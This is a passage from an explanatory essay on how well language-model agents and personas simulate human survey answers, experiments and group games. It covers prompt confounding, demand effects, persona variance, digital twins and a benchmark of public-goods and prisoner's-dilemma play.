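in place of β. (Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) Say that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points, but that the dearer product also tends to be fresher and to stand next to dearer rivals, which together raise the chance by 6 points per dollar. Customers will then seem to lose only 4 points of interest per dollar. If the other influences add 12 points, people will seem to prefer higher prices.

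Gui and Toubia define a prompting strategy as a function s that turns each question q into a prompt. They call a strategy ambiguous if s(q₁) = s(q₂) for two questions with different correct answers, and they prove that no model can answer every question correctly under an ambiguous strategy. In their proof, the model receives the same prompt for both questions, so it gives the same answer to both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

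The theorem holds for any model, however capable, but it doesn't rule out a model that gets every experiment right. A model that always took the first reading would do so, and would fail only on questions that nobody running an experiment asks. The upside-down U is the evidence that GPT-4o mini doesn't always take the first reading. The theorem adds only that better models can't be relied on to guess which reading the researcher intends.

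Adding facts to the prompt may not make clear which variable is the treatment. In another of Gui and Toubia's examples, a customer has read an article about sugar and health and now sees a soft drink with 39 grams of sugar, a price of $4.99 and a new tax. The treatment could be the price, the article or the sugar label.

### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia propose describing the experiment in the prompt. Researchers usually hide a study's design from human participants, which is called blinding, because people who know what a study is about may change their behaviour to suit it. In their unblinded prompt for the grocery study, Gui and Toubia tell the model that a customer is taking a survey, that the price is drawn at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw.

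The average error fell for every GPT model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1 per cent and over 60 per cent. Kong and colleagues took their purchasing task from the grocery study, and found that a description of the design was enough for that task.

Gui and Toubia also trained GPT-4o mini on the human answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In some runs they mixed in Amazon purchase records, which are a poor guide to demand because they omit decisions not to buy. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

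| Training | Blinded test prompt | Unblinded test prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey, blinded | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Survey, unblinded | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Survey and Amazon, blinded | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Survey and Amazon, unblinded | 14.5 | 12.0 |

The first row is less encouraging than the percentages suggest. Someone who answered "50 per cent" for every product and price could never be off by more than 50 points, so the untrained, blinded model did worse than a person with no information. Unblinding the model by telling it about the experiment still left an error of about 40 points, too large for a shop to use. Training on the human survey data made a much larger difference. After that training, unblinding reduced the error by only about two more points, and its main benefit was to protect the model from the misleading Amazon records.

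GPT's error of 9.7 points with a well-chosen persona is lower than any error in this table. The comparison is rough, because the two errors are for different groups of people, but it suggests that unblinding may not be the strongest remedy. But a researcher without human data wouldn't have known to stop after the fifteenth fact.

It is also unclear which part of the unblinded prompt helped. The model is "a customer" in the blinded prompt and "an expert in predicting customer behavior" in the unblinded one. The unblinded prompt also includes the lowest and highest price, from which the model can work out whether $12 is a lot for this product. Gui and Toubia changed the role, the price information and the description of the experiment all at once, so any of the three could explain the improvement.

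The human participants may not have been entirely blind either. Each saw 40 products in a row, some free and some at twice the normal price, and many must have suspected that the prices were arbitrary. The model received every question separately, so telling it about the draw may have given it information that the participants had already noticed.

### Keeping the agents in the dark

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, demand the opposite. They study simulated societies, and they want agents who don't know that they are in an experiment. The name comes from six principles for any simulation that is meant to support claims about people:

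- Profile: the agents differ in background, personality or values.
- Interaction: they respond to what other agents do or say, and not to a summary that the researcher wrote.
- Memory: they keep a record of what has happened and update it.
- Minimal control: the prompt contains only what the simulation needs in order to run.
- Unawareness: the agents cannot work out the hypothesis or the design.
- Realism: the researcher compares the results with data about people, and not only with a theoretical model.

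The fourth and fifth are based on well-known problems with human participants. Participants who guess the aim of a study may try to produce the expected result, which psychologists call a demand effect. Some behave differently because someone is watching, or give the answer that makes them look good. A language model may also recognise a classic experiment from its training data.

To find out how common such problems are, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 576 simulations from 350 papers published by May 2026. At least 91.1 per cent of the simulations broke one or more of the principles, and only 14 clearly met all six. Many papers gave incomplete prompts or linked to empty code repositories, so the true share that broke a principle is probably higher.

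Six language models from 2026 read the original instructions and tried to name the phenomenon under study and explain how it works. They succeeded in 65.2 per cent of cases. In an earlier version of the review, from January 2026, five older models succeeded in 47.6 per cent of cases on a much smaller set of papers. The change of papers may explain part of the increase, but the newer models are very likely better at the task too.

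A model may be able to name an experiment when asked without thinking of it while playing a part. Students can often identify a famous study from a description, but many of them would still behave naturally as participants if nobody asked them to name it. The 65.2 per cent figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often recognition affects the results.

An instruction fails the test for minimal control if the simulation could run without it but the reported phenomenon would probably disappear. In a study of rumours, "talk to your neighbours" passes and "be sceptical" fails. By this standard, the models that judged the prompts found steering in 50.6 per cent of the simulations. They may have been too strict, since in the January version the models often objected to personality traits that human judges considered a normal part of a persona.

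### Five simulations, run again

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five published simulations, first as the original researchers had designed them and then in line with the principles.

| Simulation | Original design | Revised design | Result of the revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake news among 30 agents | Tells agents to favour news that fits their beliefs | Omits this instruction | Share of believers falls from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent |
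| Friends and enemies in groups of three | Lists who likes whom | Agents have personalities and find out by talking | Share of "balanced" groups falls from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent |
| A message passed along a chain of 15 | Asks for accuracy | Omits this request | The message changes faster |
| Following the crowd on multiple-choice questions | States how many others chose each answer | Others argue for an answer in conversation | Agents switch less often |
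| A growing network of friends | States how many friends everyone has | Newcomers chat with all members first | The network looks more like Twitter |

The fake news simulation is the clearest case. The original prompt stated that people tend towards confirmation bias (favouring information that agrees with their existing beliefs) and told the agents to do the same. Many agents repeated the instruction word for word in their reasoning and accepted the story. Without the instruction, the agents asked for independent verification, and nearly all of them rejected scientific claims such as a report of hurricanes at the equator. The gap between the two versions remained when Zhou and colleagues slightly reworded the prompts.

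If agents are prompted to show confirmation bias, that bias can't count as a finding about them. But in a study of how far a false story would spread among people with this bias, the instruction is part of the set-up, and Zhou and colleagues allow for such studies.

The groups of three test a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, which predicts that people will come to like their friends' friends and dislike their friends' enemies. Some agents cited Heider's theory to justify their choices, which is direct evidence that they recognised the experiment while taking part. Letting the agents talk made almost no difference by itself. The share of balanced groups fell when the agents received personalities and when the prompt no longer revealed the theory. But the revised version also changed the measurement. The original agents had to call each relationship positive or negative, while the new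 ones described it in their own words and a program scored the tone. Some of the drop from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent could come from lukewarm descriptions that the program had to classify as positive or negative.

In four of the five cases, Zhou and colleagues compared the revised simulation with the original, not with people. They showed that the published results depended on instructions or on information that real people wouldn't have, but not that 32.8 per cent is closer than 56.1 per cent to the share of people who would believe the stories. Only the network simulation had a human benchmark, and the revised version came closer to it, which is encouraging.

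The agents in these five simulations ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini, all old models by late 2026. To keep clues out of the revised prompts, Zhou and colleagues discarded any that let GPT-4o identify the theory. A current model might still identify it from the prompts they kept. Zhou and colleagues know of no way to erase an experiment from a trained model, but they point to models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data should not include experiments that psychologists devised later.

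### Predicting a shopper and playing one

Gui and Toubia want the model to know about the experiment, while Zhou and colleagues want it not to. These demands conflict less than they appear to, partly because they concern different tasks. In the unblinded grocery prompt, the model predicts a customer's answer rather than playing the customer, and the prompt states that the customer doesn't know about the random prices. A human market researcher making this prediction would also know the design, and nobody would consider that a flaw. In a simulated society, the agents are supposed to be the people themselves. If they cite Heider's theory while choosing their friends, their choices are poor evidence for it.

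The two teams also worry about different information. Stating in the prompt that prices are random reveals how the researcher assigned the treatment, which rules out inferring from a high price that the shop is expensive. Naming a theory reveals what the researcher hopes to find, but not how the treatment was assigned. A prompt could in principle include the first kind of information and leave out the second.

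A model told that prices were set at random between zero and $16.52 can easily infer that the study is about demand, and economics textbooks say that demand falls as prices rise. If its predictions improve, it may be because the model no longer associates high prices with expensive shops, or because it is reproducing the textbook rule. These explanations are hard to separate in practice. The difference needn't matter to a shop that wants a forecast, but it matters to a researcher who wants to test the rule. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that unblinding may remove the confounding while altering the psychological process that the simulation was supposed to imitate.

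*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much the name of an experiment can matter. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, participants judged which of three lines matched another in length, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Bose puts the human conformity rate at about 37 per cent. Bose presented the simulated participants with either a routine group task or a replication of Asch's experiment. Half of them judged lines, and the others matched strings of invented symbols, a task that the training data were less likely to contain.

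| Model | Lines, unnamed | Lines, named | Symbols, unnamed | Symbols, named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

When GPT-OSS conformed, it often stated the correct answer first and then changed it to agree with the group. With the lines, the unnamed experiment produced no conformity and the named one produced more than twice the human rate. A researcher who had run only the named experiment with symbols, which produced 39.2 per cent conformity, might have reported a success.

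The name made no difference in an experiment on anchoring, where people's estimates move towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. The number had no effect on GPT-OSS's estimates when the model could already give the true answer, but the estimates followed it almost completely when the quantity was fictional. Bose also notes that "the Asch conformity experiment" may work as an instruction because it contains the word "conformity", even if the model retrieves nothing about Asch.

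An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the role and the information independently. The model would either play the customer or predict the customer's answer. In each role, it would receive one of three prompts: the question alone, the question with a statement that the price is a random draw, or the question with both that statement and the result the researchers expect. All six versions would mention the same range of prices. With the original study's 40 products, 11 prices and 50 repetitions, the experiment would need 132,000 short replies from the model, and the human answers already exist.

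If Gui and Toubia are right about the cause, the statement about the draw should reduce the error in both roles, and the prices the model invents for past purchases should no longer vary with the stated price. If the change of role caused the improvement, the error should be lower in the predictor role than in the customer role, even with the bare question.

To detect demand effects, the researchers could tell half the agents that sales are expected to fall as prices rise, and the other half that sales are expected to rise, as they sometimes do for luxury goods. Agents that follow whichever prediction they were given are obeying the prompt. Bose proposes a similar check that gives the experiment the wrong name. The test would be even more demanding with a treatment that has no effect on people, such as the co-operative's blue payment notice, because agents could not then rely on textbook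 economics instead of the stated prediction.

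## Differences between people

Suppose six residents of the housing co-operative each say how much they would pay per month towards repairs. A language model then answers the same question six times, each time with a persona for a different resident.

| Resident | Real answer | Simulated answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann, retired | $10 | $25 |
| Ben, retired | $40 | $30 |
| Carla, retired | $70 | $20 |
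| Dev, working | $0 | $35 |
| Ella, working | $20 | $30 |
| Femi, working | $40 | $40 |
| Average | $30 | $30 |

The simulated average is exactly right, so it would give the co-operative a good estimate of its income. However, the real answers range from $0 to $70, and the simulated ones only from $20 to $40. Three residents would willingly pay a $40 charge, but only one would in the simulation. Retired residents offer $20 more on average than working residents, while their personas offer $10 less than the working personas. The simulated answers are wrong by an average of $20 per resident, so guessing $30 for everyone would have been just as accurate.

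The fourth premise, that personas reproduce the differences between people, can therefore hold for one target and fail for another. The spread of answers matters if the residents will vote on the charge, the difference between groups matters if the co-operative is considering exempting pensioners, and individual answers matter if it wants to know who will fall behind. If a simulation got every individual answer right, the average, the spread and the group differences would also be right, but a correct average doesn't guarantee that any of the others are correct.

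### Averages and groups

Verasight, a company that surveys real people and so has an interest in the outcome, has tested simulated samples several times. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* reports that in earlier tests on frequently asked political questions, the simulated totals came within four percentage points of the human ones. Within demographic groups, the average error was 10 points, and it could reach 30 points for the smallest groups. The totals were more accurate because many of these errors cancelled out.

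The American midterm elections of November 2026 made it possible to test simulated surveys on new results. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated surveys of 14 Senate races missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, more than the 6.4 points for averages of real polls on the same day. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is about 4 points in each party's share, so the simulated averages were again roughly right.

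The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reported less favourable findings in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared high-quality opinion polls with the answers of digital twins, which are simulated participants that each represent one real person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In another chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues report that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

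In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) examined group differences in ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Three leading models answered questions on seven topics, from health to crime, using personas defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The survey's overall average was a more accurate estimate of a group's answers than the models' answers were. The same is true in the co-operative, where an estimate of $30 for both groups misses each group's true average by $10, while the personas miss by $15.

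A model that placed every group 10 points too high would fail this comparison even if its differences between groups were correct. But Ratto also found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, and that they compressed the differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Across all the questions, they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Two models could also misrepresent the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction worked out for one model may make another worse.

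*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) cites two more favourable results. In a comparison with 67,201 people in 74 countries, language models recovered most of the demographic patterns in people's preferences, but only about half of the cultural ones. In an analysis of European data, adding the name of the country to the persona raised the median correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. A model can still get the size of a group's leaning wrong when it gets the direction right.

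### Why a model both shrinks and exaggerates differences

One cause is simple arithmetic. Suppose every agent gives whichever answer is most common in its group.

| | Group A says yes | Group B says yes | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First question, people | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| First question, agents | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Second question, people | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Second question, agents | 100% | 100% | None |

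The agents turn a modest disagreement into total opposition on one question and show no disagreement on the other, where people disagree more. Real models are seldom this extreme, but any model that leans towards the typical answer for a group will make both kinds of error.

The weight that a model gives to each fact in the persona can have the same effect. In the simplest case, the difference between two groups' average answers is

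w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …

where d is how much the groups differ on one fact, and w is how strongly that fact affects the answer. Imagine that on a five-point scale of worry about climate change, people who care a lot about nature score 0.4 points higher than those who don't, and people in one country score 0.4 points higher than people in another. If the model's weights are 1.0 for caring about nature and 0.1 for the country, it will exaggerate the first difference and nearly erase the second.

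Suchecki and Florès found similar errors in the weights. They built 14,000 personas from the answers of participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona stated the person's country, nine facts such as age and health, and how much the person cared about 21 values, such as following rules or protecting nature. In October 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions for these personas, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion, and the researchers compared the answers with those of the real people.

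The 21 values accounted for roughly a third of what the personas could predict among people, more than half for Gemini, and about seven tenths for GPT-5-mini. Country mattered less for the models than among people. The value closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate. When the researchers withheld the most influential fact from GPT-5-mini, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

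A fact may also affect the answer merely because the prompt mentions it. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that when researchers changed one demographic detail of a persona at a time, the models responded to every detail, even where human data did not support a difference. Similarly, a competitor's price determined the purchases of Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers.

### People who look alike on paper

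Two retired women from the same town, with similar incomes and values, can still disagree about immigration. To measure how much of this disagreement a simulation reproduces, Suchecki and Florès divided the variance of the answers into a part that the persona predicts and a part that it does not. The table gives both parts as percentages of the total human variance.

| | Predicted by the persona | Unexplained | Total |
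| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 19.2 | 80.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 25.5 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8 | 14.7 | 61.5 |

Gemini's answers vary almost as much in total as people's, but most of its variation is between personas, while most human variation is between people who fit the same persona. Checking only the total would miss this difference. In a simulated society, agents with the same profile would agree far too often and agents with different profiles too rarely. A researcher might then report polarisation caused by the personas.

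Some of the unexplained human variation comes from carelessness and misunderstanding, which researchers may not want to reproduce. This cannot explain the whole gap between human and model variation, because the gap remained when Suchecki and Florès allowed for as much as half of the human variance being noise. Running the model repeatedly does little to restore the missing variation. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the differences between runs amounted to only 12 per cent of the unexplained human variance.

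The agents' opinions were also more closely related to one another than people's were. Suchecki and Florès estimated how many independent patterns are needed to describe the answers to all 15 questions, and got nearly ten for people but only about five for each model. A researcher who knows an agent's views on a few subjects can therefore infer more about its remaining views than they could for a person.

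For these 15 questions, a testable version of the premise could be:

> The variance in the simulated answers that is not explained by the persona will be between 70 and 90 per cent of the total variance in the human answers. A value outside that range counts as failure.

Both models fail by a wide margin. They were small or fast, and the prompt asked them to play "a consumer", which is an odd role for questions about religion and politics. A stronger model with a better prompt might come closer.

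### Agents built from interviews

Many researchers have tried to capture individuals by giving the model much more than a profile. In 2024, Park, who had led the work on the simulated town, and a new group of colleagues built agents of 1,052 Americans, each based on a two-hour interview with the person and on survey answers. Dahiya (2026) reports in *Mind the Gaps* that the agents reproduced participants' answers roughly 85 per cent as accurately as the participants did when they answered the same questions again two weeks later.

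That figure does not mean that the agents got 85 per cent of the answers right. As *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains, it is a ratio:

relative accuracy = (share of the person's answers that the agent matches) / (share that the person repeats)

If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers and agents match 68 per cent, the relative accuracy is 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85. The division is meant to avoid penalising an agent for failing to predict answers that the person would not repeat.

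However, the ratio can be high even for an agent that has no information about individuals. Suppose 70 per cent of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their answers 80 per cent of the time. An agent that answers yes for everybody matches 70 per cent of the answers, so its relative accuracy is 0.70 / 0.80, or 87.5 per cent.

Human retest consistency is a useful standard of comparison, but an agent can exceed it, so a score of 100 per cent doesn't mean perfection either. In Abdel Haq and colleagues' model of choices between life stories, people answer at random 30 per cent of the time, and two answers from the same person match in about 74.5 per cent of cases. An agent that knew the person's preference and always followed it would match 85 per cent of the answers, which is a relative accuracy of 114 per cent (85 divided by 74.5).

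A researcher can avoid the first problem by also reporting how much the agent improves on an uninformed guess, as a share of the gap between that guess and the retest figure. If guessing matches 70 per cent of people's answers, people repeat 80 per cent of their own answers and the agent matches 72 per cent, the agent's relative accuracy is 90 per cent, but it has closed only a fifth of the gap.

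Dahiya notes that the interviews narrowed the gaps in accuracy between groups, compared with personas that contained only demographic facts. But *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of such studies, reports that the interviews gave no advantage in economic games, which are the part of that research most similar to the co-operative's problem.

### Twins that miss the person

A later project, Twin-2K-500, built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their survey answers. On average, according to Dahiya, the twins scored 0.717 on a measure of individual accuracy, which was 87.7 per cent of the human retest score. The measure is

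1 − (average distance between predicted and real answers) / (highest possible distance)

On a five-point scale, a twin that answers 4 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Twins that stick to middle answers can also score fairly high on this measure. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a twin that always answers 3 is off by 1.2 points on average and scores 1 − 1.2/4 = 0.70. The real questions differed in format and in how the answers were spread, so the Twin-2K-500 twins may have done much better than a constant guess, but we can't tell from the score alone.

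Giving the same answer for every person does not raise the correlation between twins' answers and people's answers. When researchers gave twins of the same people new material in 19 preregistered studies, the average correlation between a twin's answer and the corresponding person's answer was only about 0.20. The twins also varied less than the people. Dahiya cites further work in which statistical relationships estimated from twins often differed in size from the human ones and sometimes had the opposite sign. A researcher who used twins to study what makes people generous could therefore conclude that a factor increases generosity when it actually reduces it.

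The agents of Suchecki and Florès had much thinner personas but did slightly better on their own 15 questions, correlating with the matched individuals at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. The 31 facts in each persona predicted only 19.2 per cent of the variance in people's answers. Even the best prediction made by adding up the effect of each fact would therefore correlate with those answers at only about √0.192 = 0.44. So a good part of the failure comes from how little 31 facts reveal about a person, and a better model could recover only the rest.

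The same agents came much closer to the typical answer for their profile, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.55. They are therefore reasonable tools for comparing broad segments of a population, one of the uses Suchecki and Florès recommend, but poor substitutes for individuals such as Ann or Dev.

### Variation from round to round

In a simulation with many rounds, one person's behaviour can also vary from round to round. Suppose two sellers each set a price in every round. In one market, the first seller always charges $20 and the second always charges $40. In another, both alternate between $20 and $40. The standard deviation of all the prices is $10 in both markets, but it comes entirely from differences between the sellers in the first market and from changes in each seller's price over time in the second.

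*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared people and language models over 60 rounds of an auction. The seller chooses a reserve price (the lowest price at which the item may be sold) from 0 to 100, and then learns what the bidders were willing to pay. The human data came from 40 participants, and each of three models played 40 agents with the demographic details of real people.

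| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 27.3 | 23.2 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.8 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 8.2 | 34.1 |

Anyone who compared only the profits would conclude that the models play much like people. To measure the variety of prices within a round, Feng and colleagues used entropy,

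−Σ P(x) × log₂ P(x)

where P(x) is the share of sellers who chose price x. If n prices are equally common, the entropy is log₂ n. The human value of 5.08 corresponds to about 34 equally common prices, and GPT-4o's value of 1.43 to fewer than three.

The standard deviations combine differences between sellers with changes by the same seller, and the entropy compares different sellers in the same round. Neither measures how much one person fluctuates, but Feng and colleagues also report that the models varied less from round to round. Part of the human variation was a response to competition. People raised their average price from about 15 with one bidder to nearly 40 with ten, while the models' prices levelled off once there were four bidders.

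In a second experiment, participants ordered newspapers for 30 rounds without knowing how many they would sell. People ordered 164 on average and GPT-4o ordered 158, but the standard deviation was 61 for people and 21 for GPT-4o. A distributor that used the simulation to plan its warehouse would be unprepared for many of the real orders.

The obvious ways of adding variety did not work well. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect on the auction prices. When Feng and colleagues instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to seek risk, the standard deviation of its prices rose to 22.8, almost exactly the human figure, but its average price rose to 63. With the same instruction, GPT-4o set prices so high that it sold the item in only 8 per cent of rounds.

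### Richer data and fine-tuning

Defenders of these simulations can reply that most of the errors come from giving the model too little human data, and the auction results support this. Feng and colleagues showed GPT-4o a person's first 30 rounds and asked it to continue in the same way for the remaining 30. The average price became 27.1, the standard deviation 21.9 and the entropy 4.62, all close to the human values. The largest gap between the simulated and human cumulative distributions of prices fell from 41 percentage points to 5.

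Shuffling the rounds made almost no difference to this result. GPT-4o therefore seems to have picked up a person's usual prices, and how these depended on the number of bidders, more than how the person learned over time. In one published example, GPT-4o missed a sudden change of strategy. It also wrote all 30 prices in a single reply, so unlike an agent in a simulated market, it never had to react to the outcome of its own decisions.

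Changing how the model expresses its answer can also help. Suchecki and Florès describe a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which the model replies in its own words, and a program then compares the reply with reference statements to place it on the scale. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's ranking of the products at about 90 per cent of human retest reliability, with a realistic spread of answers. Matching the averages and spread may be enough for a company choosing between toothpastes.

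More data and computation have brought smaller gains for individuals. According to Suchecki and Florès, richer information about the participants in the 19 twin studies improved the relative differences between twins but did not recover people's exact answers. They also cite Pew's finding that match rates were similar whether the models reasoned a little or a lot. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes the company's attempt to build the strongest simulated poll it could. The poll recovered the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and on breakdowns by group.

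The highest recent score for individual accuracy comes from Dahiya, whose company, Semilattice, sells simulated audiences. Dahiya sorted public writing into clusters of similar authors and fine-tuned the open model Gemma 4 12B separately for each cluster. In a test on merchants who take card payments, the median cluster scored 0.775, compared with 0.717 for the Twin-2K-500 twins. The two figures are hard to compare because a language model extracted the merchants' questions and "real" answers from what they had written, whereas the people in Twin-2K-500 filled in a survey. The errors were also large, with a typical standard deviation of almost two positions on the answer scale.

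Fine-tuning on actual survey answers has a firmer basis. Kolluri and colleagues used it to bring predictions for unseen experiments closer to the human distribution. But Dahiya notes that matching the distribution better can make individual predictions less accurate, and a short calculation explains why. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people who fit a persona would answer yes. An agent that always says yes matches 70 per cent of them but has no spread at all. An agent that says yes 70 per cent of the time has exactly the right spread, but it matches a given person with probability

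0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

More information about each person would reduce this conflict, and a persona that completely determined the answer would remove it. Otherwise, a researcher has to decide whether the agents should guess each resident's answer as accurately as possible or disagree with one another as much as the residents do. If the agents will go on to talk and bargain, matching the residents' level of disagreement is usually more important.

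## Interaction in groups

A simulation can model nearly every individual correctly and still get the group's behaviour wrong. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, illustrates this with an imaginary crowd in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 shrinks the riot from 100 people to one. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

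Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at step t. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. The outcome depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, so knowing the average is not enough. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 15. About five people will riot without any company, and the number of rioters grows from 5 to 9, 14, 23, 46 and 92, and then to everyone. Now suppose a simulation reproduces the average exactly but only half the standard deviation, a shortfall like the one in GPT-4o's auction prices. The chance that even one of 100 agents is willing to start is about 4 per cent, so the simulation will almost always predict that nothing happens.

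Agents that are too consistent can cause a similar error, because a simulated crowd whose members never act on impulse could stall where a real one would not. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people act against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time, mostly when the number of participants was close to the threshold. They drew crowds of 100 at random from a population with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone kept strictly to their threshold, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With occasional lapses, all the crowds reached full participation, because eventually someone joined before their threshold was met and this led others to join. Groups of ten remained hard to predict even with the lapses.

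Small errors in how agents respond to one another can also build up over time. Suppose four players of the public goods game each start by giving 10 of their 20 points. If each then gives 90 per cent of the group's average from the previous round, contributions fall to 3.9 points by the tenth round, whereas at 105 per cent they rise to 15.5. The two groups are only 1.5 points apart in the second round, so a test of single answers might well miss the difference. Researchers therefore have to use whole groups to test the fifth premise, that agents react to one another and adapt over time as people do.

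### Five games with human results

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) presents SILICA, a benchmark that compares groups of agents with published results from human groups.

| Game | How it works | Human reference values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Two players choose ten times whether to cooperate. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns nothing and the other earns 5. | Cooperation in 20 to 50 per cent of choices |
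| Public goods game | Four players, ten rounds, with or without the option to punish | Contributions of 50 per cent of the endowment in the first round and 15 per cent in the last, and higher with punishment |
| Bargaining | One-off ultimatum, dictator and trust games | Ultimatum offers of 40 per cent, dictator gifts of 28 per cent, and 50 per cent sent in the trust game |
| 11–20 game | Two players each request 11 to 20 points and receive them. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 more. | 17 is the most common request |
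| Naming game | 24 players meet in random pairs and try to choose the same name from a list of ten | The group always settles on one name, and a committed minority of 21 to 25 per cent can change it |

Bin Tareaf ran these games on twelve open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, using a single consumer graphics card. The same model played every agent in a run. The published record contains 9,115 runs.

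A model counts as matching people if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between its average and the human value lies entirely within a tolerance. The tolerance is 10 percentage points of the endowment for public goods contributions and 5 percentage points of the pot for ultimatum offers. Bin Tareaf deposited the tolerances in a public archive about three hours before the first run in the record, so they could not have been adjusted to fit these results.

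### Right at the start, wrong at the end

Eight of the eleven models with enough runs matched the human average in the first round of the public goods game, but none matched it in the last round. Seven of the models contributed more at the end than at the beginning, three contributed the same amount, and one contributed less. The table gives average contributions, as percentages of the endowment, for people, five of the models and one hand-written rule.

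| | First round | Last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 50 | 15 |
| Conditional cooperator (hand-written rule) | 48 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 99 |

A conditional cooperator, which bases its own contribution on what the others give, reproduced the decline in human contributions and predicted the end of the game better than any of the eleven language models. But this rule may not suit other games. Another hand-written agent, which learns to repeat whatever has worked, cooperated in 42 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds, within the human range. In the public goods game, however, its contributions fell by only three percentage points. Language models appeal to researchers partly because they do not need a new rule for each game, but these results show that they can be less accurate than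 a simple rule that suits the game.

The first-round matches are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a program that always answered "10", half the endowment, would have passed the first-round test too. Half is an obvious choice for a player with no better idea, and Qwen3 14B gave exactly half on average in both the first and last rounds.

SILICA's tolerances turn the fifth premise into a claim about how the game develops:

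> In groups of four, simulated participants who each receive 20 points per round will contribute an average of 8 to 12 points in the first round and 1 to 5 points in the tenth. The prediction fails if either average falls outside its range.

If a model fails, the researcher can look for the cause by giving a single agent an invented history in which the others gave 4, 10 or 16 points, and seeing how much it contributes next. Comparing its answers with human results on conditional cooperation would show whether it responds too generously to others' contributions or hardly responds at all.

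None of the twelve models cooperated at a human rate in the prisoner's dilemma. Ten cooperated at least 73 per cent of the time, and the other two at most 7 per cent. Qwen1.5 7B cooperated in 7 per cent of rounds, while Qwen2.5 7B, a later model of the same size from the same developer, cooperated in every round. A researcher who updated the model between two studies could easily attribute this difference to something else that had changed.

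Larger models matched human behaviour more closely in some games. Bin Tareaf measured how far each model's requests in the 11–20 game were from the human distribution, as a fraction of the range of possible requests. In the Qwen3 family, this distance fell from 0.64 for the 4-billion-parameter model to 0.06 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The largest Qwen3 model also came closest to people's final contributions in the public goods game, but its initial contributions were much lower than people's. In the Qwen2.5 family, the larger model's final contributions were further from the human value than the smaller model's.

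### Punishment that lowers contributions

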